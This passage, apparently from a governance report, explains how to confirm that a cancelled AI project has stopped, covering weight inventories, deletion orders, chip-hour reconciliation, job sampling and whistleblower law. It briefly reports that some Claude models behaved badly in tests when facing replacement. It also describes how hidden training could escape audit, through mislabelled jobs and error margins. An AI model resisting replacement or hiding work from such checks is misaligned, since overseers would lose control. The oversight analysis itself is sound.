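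Agents can also keep producing changes after everyone has left a project. Sumner's team continuously runs a program that searches Bun for faults and passes them to Claude, which proposes repairs for a person to review. If a company cancelled a project but forgot to switch off a system like this, new repairs would keep arriving in the code, and an auditor might mistake them for the work of a secret team. Whoever closes the project should list its automated jobs along with its staff, and set an end date for each.

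## Securing model weights, code, data and other materials

A cancelled project's materials may still be in storage after its staff have left and its budget has closed, and whoever holds them can restart the work later. The Church Committee's *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976), the record of three days of Senate hearings, describes one of the best-documented examples. About 11 grams of shellfish toxin stayed in a CIA storeroom for five years after President Nixon had ordered such stocks destroyed. A CIA official estimated that this was enough to kill at least 14,000 people if swallowed.

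### How the order travelled

From 1952 the CIA paid the Army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to develop poisons and ways of delivering them, and later to keep a stockpile for the agency. Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of them. On 14 February 1970 he also renounced toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, and ordered the destruction of all stocks not needed for defensive research. A secret memorandum to the director of the CIA and others set out the toxin policy on 20 February.

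Richard Helms, the director at the time, told the Church Committee (1975) that he and Thomas Karamessines, his deputy for operations, had agreed to end the programme. Karamessines gave the instruction orally to Sidney Gottlieb, who ran the agency's technical division. Helms thought the written memorandum would have gone from him to Karamessines and no further, because the White House restricted the circulation of secret documents. Gottlieb later told Karamessines that he had carried out the instruction, and Karamessines told Helms. Helms had known both men for years and said that a discussion with them was "as good as writing it in letters of blood". He accepted their word without searching any storerooms.

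Nathan Gordon, the chemist who headed the branch responsible for the storeroom, told the Church Committee that nobody had ordered him to find or destroy anything. He said he drafted a memorandum in mid-February giving Helms the option of moving the stockpile to a private laboratory in Baltimore, but Gottlieb decided not to send it and to end the project instead. Gordon then told the Army that it could do as it liked with the CIA's stocks.

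Some days later, Gordon said, an Army engineer named Charles Senseney telephoned to ask whether the CIA wanted its 5 grams of shellfish toxin back before the Army listed them for destruction. Gordon consulted his project officer and a technical adviser, accepted the offer and told none of his superiors. Senseney said instead that his division chief had told colleagues that the CIA wanted its toxin back, though he supposed that the Army had first asked the CIA what to do with it.

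### Why the chemists kept it

William Colby, the CIA director in 1975, told the Church Committee that a "middle-grade officer" had made a wrong decision. The officer saw no sense in destroying a toxin that was so costly and difficult to isolate. Helms also thought someone had disobeyed an order.

Gordon denied it, arguing that the toxin was a chemical, not a biological agent, and that Nixon's order applied to the Defense Department, not the CIA. The first argument is weak, because Nixon's public announcement described toxins as chemical substances and still ordered their destruction. Gordon's draft memorandum had also noted that the order included toxin weapons and listed shellfish toxin among the stocks at risk. He told the senators that his branch had "rethought the question" afterwards. On the second argument, Helms said that the order certainly applied to the CIA, but Gordon had never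 seen the memorandum addressed to the agency's director.

The witnesses also disagreed about the order of events, which affects how much blame Gordon deserves. According to Colby, the retired branch chief remembered receiving the toxin first. His superior then told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials, and he passed this on without mentioning the toxin already in his storeroom. Gordon testified publicly that he gave up the whole stockpile before accepting the toxin. In Colby's version, Gordon knew that his superiors wanted the materials destroyed, but by his own account he knew only that they wanted to end a project.

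Gordon also confirmed that his group had discussed whether a future president might want such a poison, though he called this a philosophical conversation. Nobody did research with the toxin in the five years the CIA kept it.

### What the inventories left out

According to Gordon's draft, the CIA's stockpile "did not appear on the inventory list" that Fort Detrick had prepared in January 1970, but that list excluded toxins anyway. An Army toxin inventory dated 17 February listed a little over 2 grams. Yet the two cans that reached the CIA held almost 11 grams, and their labels gave an inventory date of 18 February.

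Gordon had expected 5 grams, so he concluded that the rest belonged to the Army. Robert Andrews, an adviser to the Defense Department's general counsel, thought all of it was probably the CIA's, because both labels had the number of an account that held CIA money. The hearings did not settle who owned it. Fort Detrick had also sent shellfish toxin to more than 60 institutions, some of them abroad, and Andrews knew of no express authority for those shipments.

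The CIA's records were no better. Gordon had never made an inventory of the storeroom, which held about half a gram of the toxin before the cans arrived.

Colby had repeatedly told employees to report any questionable past activities, and in April 1975 an officer mentioned the work at Fort Detrick. A search of the files turned up the 1952 agreement and a few later papers, but nothing to confirm that anyone had destroyed the stockpile. Investigators then searched the laboratory storerooms and found the toxin on 20 May. Andrews said a Bunsen burner would have been enough to destroy it.

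### Five failures, and their equivalents with a model

The first failure was that Gordon was told to end the project but, by his account, not to destroy the material the CIA itself held. An engineer who is told only that a model is cancelled may see no reason to delete the copy on her own server. Everyone who holds a copy should receive the written order, and if part of it is secret, they need a version they are allowed to read.

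The scope was also open to argument, at least among chemists. Helms admitted that because he was not a scientist, he could not have written a directive that covered everything Gordon raised. A director who orders staff to delete "the model" has the same problem, because staff could reasonably ask whether she means a checkpoint from halfway through training, a compressed version for phones, or another model that started from the same weights. She should draft the list of what to delete with an engineer who knows what forms the model takes.

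The inventories failed because each office counted only part of the stock and nobody compared the lists. The locked vault protected the toxin from thieves, but custody failed because the people who had decided to keep the toxin held the key. Whoever takes custody of a cancelled model should come from outside the team that built it.

Finally, nobody asked for proof of destruction. Helms had only Gottlieb's word, relayed by Karamessines. If Helms had asked for a signed record of the amount, date and method of destruction for each item, someone would have had to account for the shellfish toxin or visibly leave it out of the record.

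### Listing every copy

An auditor can check a stock of poison by arithmetic, since the amount made should equal the total used, given away, destroyed and still in store. This doesn't work for files that staff can copy, so she has to look for copies directly, using download logs, backup schedules, suppliers' records and interviews with staff.

An auditor can find exact copies of a model's weights by searching for their cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, so the housing association in the earlier example could find a copy of Lantern's weights that somebody had renamed "holiday photos". But changing even one weight changes the hash completely, so the search would miss a copy that someone had retrained or compressed. To find those, the auditor can look for unusually large files, run any suspicious model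 on a few hundred old cases, and compare its answers with Lantern's.

She should also check that the contents of the listed files match their names. Colby told the senators that the CIA had not tested the contents of the vials and was relying on the labels.

Lantern's inventory might look like this. The locations are invented.

| Item | Where copies are | Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Marlow's server, the association's archive | Delete Marlow's copy, seal the other | Marlow's deletion log, hash of the sealed file |
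| Checkpoints | Development server, nightly backups | Seal those that lawyers need, delete the rest | Server log, date the last backup expires |
| Training data | Data team's drive, one laptop | Seal one copy for complaints, delete the rest | Search of both devices |
| Code | Shared code store | Seal the scoring code, release the address-cleaning code to the repairs department | Access list, written permission |
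| Smaller model trained on Lantern's scores | Rent officers' tablets | Delete | Check of every tablet |
| Old scores | Spreadsheets and emails | Seal one set for complaints, delete the rest | Search of mailboxes and shared drives |

The last two rows are easy to forget because few people think of a spreadsheet as part of a model. The completion report should also state when the backups expire. If the association keeps them for 90 days, a file deleted on 31 March can still be restored in June.

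### Delete, seal or encrypt

Deletion is the only one of these choices meant to be permanent. Nobody can steal a model that no longer exists, and a new chief executive cannot quietly switch it back on. It suits cases where the model itself is dangerous or the organisation had no right to build it. But a mistaken deletion is also permanent. Deletion also prevents investigators from testing how the model behaved, and a tenant whom Lantern wrongly flagged may lose the best evidence of the error.

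The law may also forbid deletion for a time, because organisations often have a legal duty to preserve evidence relevant to a lawsuit or an official investigation, even if they have already ordered its destruction. For example, Colby wanted to destroy the toxin once he knew about it, but Senate leaders had asked the CIA in January 1975 not to destroy anything relevant to the inquiry. The committee lifted the ban on 18 September and suggested giving the toxin to medical researchers if that could be done safely and within the country's treaty obligations. A stop order should name the person who can release materials from such a hold, because otherwise temporary storage may last for years.

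Sealed storage keeps one copy of the materials offline, under the control of people outside the project. This preserves evidence and lets leaders reverse the cancellation later. But the copy can still be stolen, and its existence may encourage staff who expect the project to return. Requiring two people to open the storage makes misuse harder, though the two can collude. Each opening should go into a log that neither of them can edit.

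Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with a secret number, the key, can read it. It is cheap, and it makes a stolen drive useless without the key. If staff encrypted every copy from the start, destroying the key makes them all unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. Copies made before encryption stay readable. Anyone who runs the model must also decrypt it first, and could then save an unencrypted copy.

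Encryption can also enforce the two-person rule, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The custodian picks another number at random, say 3, and adds it to the key once, twice and three times to get 10, 13 and 16. She gives one of these to each of three people, along with its position in the sequence. Any two of them can work out the number that was added and subtract it to get back to 7. Someone who knows only that the second number is 13 can't do this, because the added number could be anything. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. Because any two shares are enough, the organisation can still open the file if one of the three people leaves.

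Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) publicly promises to keep the weights of every model the company has publicly released, and every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The reasons include research on older models, the interests of users attached to them, and the possibility, which the company calls speculative, that models have interests of their own. Anthropic also cites safety, because in tests some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. It hopes that a gentler retirement will make this less likely. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026).

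The promise covers retired products, so it conflicts with stop orders less than it might seem. It would not cover a model that Anthropic cancelled during training, before any significant use. A released model that later proved dangerous would be a harder case, because the company would have to keep the weights secure indefinitely or break its word. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, raised the related problem of what happens if the company closes, and suggested arranging for others to take over any weights not yet safe to release.

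For Lantern, sealing is the better choice until the complaints are over. Once the legal team's exemption ends on 30 June 2027, the association's lawyers should confirm that no claim is pending. The head of information security can then delete the sealed copy. If testers had stopped a model because it could help people make weapons, it would be safer to delete it as soon as the law allowed.

### Orders to delete models

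The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, has ordered several companies to delete models. The JOLT Digest cites earlier, more lenient settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion over privacy violations, but both kept the algorithms they had built with the data. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* dates the FTC's first use of model deletion to 2019, and Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the idea to its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had exploited Facebook data.

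The best-known early order, from 2021, concerned Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photographs. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* quotes the requirement to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. Everalbum also had to delete face data from users who had not expressly consented, and to meet reporting and compliance duties for twenty years. The FTC also listed the company's other trading names in the order, including Paravision.

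In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The order that the FTC (2023) filed against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in its shops covered the images and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom" (quoted in Mintz, 2024). Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the photos and videos, according to the HIPAA Journal.

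The FTC announced that Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete their copies. An order covering only the company's own servers would have missed those copies, much as an inventory of Fort Detrick would have missed the toxin in 60 other institutions. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid did many security assessments of its suppliers orally and had no documents to back them up.

The newest case shows how little outsiders may be able to verify. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reported that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained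 on the data and had not shared the data with third parties. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and its summary of the settlement with OkCupid and OkCupid's affiliate Match mentions no duty to delete models.

Clarifai therefore vouched for the deletion of its own material. It may well have deleted everything, but it did not say how long it had used the models, and The Next Web noted that nobody knows whether versions derived from them survive elsewhere. An inspector could have produced much better evidence than a letter by comparing a list of the models with storage records, deletion logs and customer contracts. Even a thorough search, though, cannot prove that no copy exists on an undisclosed drive.

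Such orders may become rarer. On the day the FTC announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard deleting data and algorithms as one of the "more extreme measures", but added that all options were still on the table (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Law360).

### What deletion leaves behind

Soon after the Everalbum order, the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) asked whether deleting a model destroys the intellectual property in it or only one implementation of it. Much of a deleted model's value can survive in what its engineers remember. If Lantern took forty attempts to get right, someone who remembers the last attempt may need only one to rebuild it.

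Lantern is small, so anyone with the tenant records and the code could retrain it cheaply. Deleting only its weights would therefore achieve very little, and the association has to control the data as well. Deleting a frontier model's weights achieves much more, because retraining it is so expensive. Employers can't delete what their staff know, but they can forbid them to use confidential information elsewhere.

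Deletion orders can also miss models distilled from the deleted model's outputs. A data analyst could train a reasonably good imitation of Lantern from a rent officer's spreadsheet of its scores for 20,000 tenants, along with the facts about each tenant that Lantern used. Rite Aid's order covers anything "derived" from the images, which arguably includes such an imitation. Lantern's order removes the doubt by naming outputs explicitly.

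An imitation is harder to find than to forbid, because its weights differ from the original's, so a search by hash will miss it. The head of information security should check Marlow's logs for anyone who requested an unusually large number of scores in the months before the stop, and ask them what they did with the scores. She should go back at least to the day staff first heard that the review was going badly.

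## Accounting for computing power

A hidden copy of a cancelled model does nothing until someone runs it or trains it further, and both require chips. Large AI developers record who uses their chips because there are not enough for everyone who wants them. An auditor can compare those records with the number of chips the developer has. This works well for detecting large diversions but often misses small ones.

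### How developers share out their chips

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called allocating chips "pain and suffering" (Goldman, 2026, *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*). Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at the chip company Nvidia, told Goldman that his staff mainly complained that they wanted higher limits.

Developers usually share out chips in two stages. Leaders first give each team a budget for a period such as a quarter. Engineers then submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that decides which jobs run on which chips, and when. For each job, they typically specify how many chips it needs, for how long, which project its use counts against, and how urgent it is. The scheduler starts urgent jobs first, may interrupt less urgent ones, and fills spare chips with work that can wait. It records each job, including who submitted it and when it started and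 ended.

A project's budget is poor evidence of how much computing power it uses. OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more intelligent than people. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team received far less, from a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. A cancelled project with a budget of zero may still be using chips, so a checker should look at which jobs the scheduler ran.

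Bills can be just as uninformative. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes several suppliers a minimum payment however much it uses, and that it treats compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". If someone diverted a thousand chips to a cancelled model, the invoices would probably stay the same.

### Why experiments give more cover than a large training run

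The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and $1.8 billion on inference, which means running models for users. The figures are rough because they come from documents OpenAI showed investors that September, when the last quarter was still a projection, and because Epoch had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years.

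Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, models that OpenAI never released and other research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

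| Developer and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Two more recent figures are less detailed and do not separate final runs from experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 compute at roughly half R&D and half inference. Tom's Hardware calculates that at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and the company's own use of its models.

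A final training run is fairly easy to check. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. A job that size has a plan and a start date, and many people are waiting for the result. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, so a checker can also estimate how much computing power the run should need. If the run took twice as long as that estimate implies, the checker can ask why.

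Experiments are harder to check. A large developer may run thousands of them, of all sizes. Many fail, and engineers repeat others with small changes, so an extra one looks much like the rest. Denain and Wu add that chips sit idle more during research, while staff debug code or wait between runs. This makes it hard to judge how much work a given number of chip-hours should have produced.

### Adding up the chip-hours

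The basic check is a subtraction:

unexplained use = capacity − idle time − failures − approved jobs

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100-class chips. Over 90 days they provide 216 million chip-hours. The other figures in this table are invented.

| Item | Million chip-hours | Where the checker gets the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 216.0 | Delivery records, suppliers' invoices, a count of the machines |
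| Idle time | 21.6 | Power and activity readings |
| Failures and repairs | 10.8 | Error logs, repair tickets |
| Approved jobs | 181.4 | Scheduler records, compared with a list of permitted projects |
| Unexplained use | 2.2 | What remains |

The checker should take these figures from separate sources where she can, because figures that all come from the scheduler will match even if somebody has been running jobs outside it. She also needs a dated list of what the stop order permits, especially after a partial pause like OpenAI's in August 2026.

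The unexplained 2.2 million chip-hours are 1 per cent of capacity, the same as a thousand chips running for the whole 90 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is:

1,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The assumed speed is about 40 per cent of an H100's theoretical maximum, which is slightly high. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for most training on the H800, a version of the chip that moves data more slowly. At those rates the answer would be between 1.2 and 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

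That is enough to train a useful model. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and the larger GPT-4o between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. Training methods have also improved since then. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that rate held for two years, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would now achieve what nearly 3 × 10²⁵ did in 2024, which is within the range for GPT-4o. The result would be well short of a frontier model in late 2026 but far more than a few leftover tests. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, renting the same chips would cost $3 million to $6 million.

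### How errors hide a project

None of the figures in the subtraction is exact. If the idle-time reading could be wrong by 1 per cent of capacity, an unexplained 1 per cent might be a measurement error, and a real diversion of 1 per cent might not show up. A project can therefore go undetected if it uses no more computing power than the account's margin of error.

| Error, as a share of capacity | Chips that could go unseen for 90 days | Compute | Comparison with Epoch AI's estimates |
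|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Below the range for GPT-4o mini |
| 1% | 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Within the range for GPT-4o mini |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Within the range for GPT-4o |

The same percentage error can hide more computing power at a bigger company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. One per cent of that for 90 days is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the top of the range for GPT-4o. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a 1 per cent error would be almost $100 million.

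Repeating the check helps because random errors partly cancel out. If each quarter's account is typically wrong by 1 per cent in either direction, the average of four quarters is typically wrong by half a per cent. But a thousand diverted chips would push every quarter's result in the same direction. A meter that always reads low would do the same, so the checker should have the meters tested before drawing a conclusion.

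In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose a similar check for treaties. Sensors such as power meters would estimate how much computing a data centre had done, and inspectors would compare this with the total its owner declared. The researchers expect significant errors, and think the method suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper than one per chip but less accurate. A company's own auditor should be able to get more accurate results, because she can also read the machines' logs.

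### Rented chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. This helps a checker in one respect, because a cloud provider keeps its own record of the capacity it delivered, which the developer's staff cannot edit.

But she may need records from several providers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and has built software that decides which work runs on which provider's chips. The chips include four makes, and an hour on one isn't equivalent to an hour on another. She should do the subtraction separately for each provider and type of chip. If she checks only the combined total, double-counted jobs at one provider could cancel out missing hours at another.

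Capacity also changes during a quarter. Anthropic buys extra compute at short notice when demand exceeds its capacity, and some of its long contracts deliver chips in stages. The checker should add up capacity day by day, because the number of chips on the last day may be much higher than the average for the quarter.

She also has to decide which chips to count. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a model's developer may be unable to switch those chips to research. It is better to list these chips separately, because including them makes the total larger, and a 1 per cent error in a larger total can hide a larger project.

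A provider can usually confirm that a customer reserved a machine, but may not know what the customer used it for. Asking for more detail could also give the provider information about a competitor's business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft both invest in Anthropic and compete with it, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could learn about its business from its use of their chips. For the subtraction, the checker needs only the type and number of chips and the hours.

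### Work under an approved label

Reconciliation can't detect forbidden work that someone files under a permitted project. If engineers train a cancelled model under the label "evaluation baseline", the computing hours count as approved jobs and the unexplained use is zero. To find this work, someone has to inspect individual jobs and check that their labels are true.

A sensible first step is to check whether the total for each label is plausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Inside a company, a checker might ask why the hours spent on evaluation had tripled when the number of models to evaluate had not changed.

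The next step is to compare the code, data and output of randomly chosen jobs with the approved descriptions of their projects. The reviewer should also check which weights each job started from, since an engineer will find it hard to explain why an unrelated project loaded the cancelled model.

Suppose 1 per cent of jobs are mislabelled and the reviewer recognises every mislabelled job she sees. If she picks 100 jobs at random, the chance that all of them are correctly labelled is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 per cent, so she has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one mislabelled job. If she reviews 300 jobs, that chance rises to 95 per cent.

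Reviewers also miss things. If p is the share of jobs that are mislabelled, r the share of those that a reviewer would recognise, and n the number of reviews, then:

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − p × r)ⁿ

With 1 per cent of jobs mislabelled, this gives:

| Share of mislabelled jobs recognised | Chance with 100 reviews | Chance with 300 reviews | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
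| 100% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 80% | 55% | 91% | 373 |
| 50% | 39% | 78% | 598 |
| 20% | 18% | 45% | 1,497 |

The table shows extra reviews making up for poor recognition, which happens only if each review is a fresh chance to notice something. If half of all hidden projects look completely ordinary to the reviewers, and they always recognise the other half, no number of reviews will raise the chance of finding a given project above 50 per cent. Giving the work to a reviewer who knows the cancelled project well may help more than doubling the sample.

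Reviewers will also query some honest work. If they wrongly query 2 per cent of honest jobs, 300 reviews will produce about six false alarms and, at best, about three real finds. Most queries should therefore end with an engineer correcting a label or explaining an odd experiment.

The checker is more likely to find a large job if she samples chip-hours rather than jobs. A single job that runs on a thousand chips for 90 days uses 1 per cent of the example company's capacity, but it may be one of 50,000 jobs, so a random sample of 300 jobs has only a 0.6 per cent chance of including it. If she picks 300 chip-hours at random and reviews whichever job was running in each, a project that used 1 per cent of the hours has a 95 per cent chance of appearing, whether it ran as one job or as thousands. Financial auditors do something similar when they give large invoices a greater chance of selection.

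AI may make sampling unnecessary. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that an AI system could screen all the code, experiment logs and research documents at a developer and report only what is relevant to compliance, which would protect the company's secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw the right code every time and that nobody could trick it. Even screening every job would miss hidden projects that look ordinary to the reviewer.

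### Jobs that nobody switched off

Forgotten automatic jobs are easier to find, provided the checker looks at the cancelled project's own account rather than the company's total. The invented retailer's cancelled pricing model went on retraining every Sunday night for five months. If each run took eight chip-hours, the job used about 175, which nobody would notice in a large company's accounts. But the project's own account should have shown no use. Four blocks of eight chip-hours in a month, each starting at the same minute on a Sunday, would suggest that a timer was starting the job.

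Developers are also giving more of this work to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, working alone, succeed at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 35 per cent of those that involve launching them. An agent might restart a run after its engineer has moved to another team.

On the date in the stop order, whoever runs the scheduler should block the project's label so that new jobs are rejected, cancel any jobs that are running, waiting or set to start later, and close the logins that the project's programs use. A week later, the checker should read the list of rejected jobs to find any timers and agents that are still submitting work. It is also sensible to give every job in the company a named owner, and to find a new owner or stop the job when that person leaves.

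### Research too small to find

Much useful research needs very little compute. Barnett listed 36 improvements in training methods that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, or the earlier models they were based on. Where the original papers gave enough detail, he added up the compute used in their experiments and noted the hardware. About half of the improvements would have been possible on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible with no more compute than was used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which Scher puts at around 10²¹ FLOP.

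Eight chips, or 0.008 per cent of the 100,000 in the example, could perform 10²¹ FLOP in under four days. One of the 36 improvements was the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Its experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in 28 hours at the speed assumed here. Nine of the improvements needed almost no computation, though some of these nine required many chips for a short test.

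These figures leave out failed experiments that the papers did not report, so the researchers probably used more compute than Barnett counted. He also looked only at pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and only at open models. But researchers who were short of chips could have made do with less compute.

The compute needed to develop a new method is also growing. Barnett found that it multiplied by about 2.5 each year, excluding methods that needed almost none. If this continues, the typical method in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 0.3 per cent of what the example company's chips can do in 90 days, so a very careful account might detect it. Scher adds that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large models, so researchers eventually have to test them in larger experiments, which are easier to notice.

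Further training of a cancelled model can also use too little compute to notice. For its 2024 estimate, Epoch AI assumed that training OpenAI's o-series reasoning models took between 1 and 30 per cent as much compute as training the models they were built on. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, 1 per cent is 10²³ FLOP, or 0.03 per cent of the example company's capacity for the quarter. Finding and securing every copy of the weights therefore protects against this better than counting chip-hours.

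Accounting for compute can show that any unapproved use of the listed chips was probably below a certain size. A checker who finds nothing should report that size, how many jobs she reviewed, and how reliably the reviewers recognised mislabelled work in a trial. The accounting cannot show that all research on a cancelled project has stopped, or that nobody is running the model on a computer missing from the inventory, whether a desktop machine or an undeclared data centre.

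## Reports from staff, signed statements and independent audit

Colleagues may know about hidden work that leaves almost no trace in an organisation's accounts. An auditor who samples computing jobs may pass over a run labelled "evaluation baseline", while an engineer who works nearby knows which model it trains. The CIA found its shellfish toxin only after an officer spoke up. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert AI projects.

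### What a colleague needs before reporting

Staff can report a breach of a stop order only if they know about the order. The Google staff who tracked Dragonfly's code had no clear order to compare the changes with. Whoever stops a project should send a short notice to the old team and to anyone likely to come across what remains of the project, such as storage administrators, finance staff and the people who run the job scheduler. The notice should give the project's names, the date work ends and any exemptions. Without the exemptions, colleagues might report Lantern's legal team whenever it ran the archived model to answer a complaint.

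The colleague also needs a way to report without revealing their identity to their manager. An anonymous web form is a start, but it should let the auditor ask follow-up questions, because "there's something odd on the storage server" is too vague to act on. Anonymity is weak in a small team. If only three people can open a folder, a report about it must have come from one of them. The auditor can make the source harder to identify by requesting records for several projects at once.

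Reports should go to someone outside the chain of command that runs the work. If the head of research is hiding a training run, reporting it to them only warns them to hide it more carefully. At the housing association, staff could write to the head of internal audit, or to the chair of the board if the report concerned her or the chief executive.

### Whether the law protects the report

California and the European Union have laws on staff reports about AI, and the US Congress is considering one. None of them covers breaking a company's own stop order by itself, so an employee has to show that continuing the work also did something the law does cover.

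California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named OpenAI in January as the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds. Anthropic very probably meets them too, judging by its spending on compute.

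Any employee of such a company may report a violation of SB 53 to the government. A large developer has to follow the safety framework it publishes, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks or how it manages them. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to stop training any model that reaches a certain level of danger, and a team secretly keeps training one. An employee could report a breach of the framework, and perhaps a false statement if the company had announced that training was over. But if the company had cancelled the model to save money, continuing to train it in secret would normally not violate SB 53.

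SB 53 also protects some reports about dangers that break no law, but only when they come from "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI considers it unclear how many staff that includes. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines this as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. Contractors have no protection at all, although developers often hire them to test models. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) attributes the narrower eligibility to late amendments.

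The EU's AI Office has accepted reports through a secure online inbox since November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions. The inbox is for breaches of the AI Act. For example, someone could report a provider that withdrew a model because it could not meet the Act's requirements but kept supplying it under another name.

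Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported that people who used the inbox early on had no legal protection against retaliation, and that the Commission acknowledged this gap. According to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), protection would begin on 2 August 2026.

The main federal proposal in the United States is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. That would cover many reports that staff ignored a stop order issued for safety reasons, because continuing work on a model after testers found it dangerous is not an appropriate response. The bill would also protect reports of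 security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, which might include an unrecorded copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

| | Whom it protects | Who may receive the report | When a broken stop order would qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees of frontier developers, with wider rights for covered employees | Government authorities, managers, colleagues with authority to investigate | If the work also breaches the developer's safety framework, makes its statements on catastrophic risk materially false, or poses a catastrophic risk |
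| EU AI Act inbox | People with a professional connection to the provider | The AI Office | If the work also breaches the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | If the work also breaks federal law, leaves a substantial and specific danger unaddressed, or exposes advanced AI to theft |

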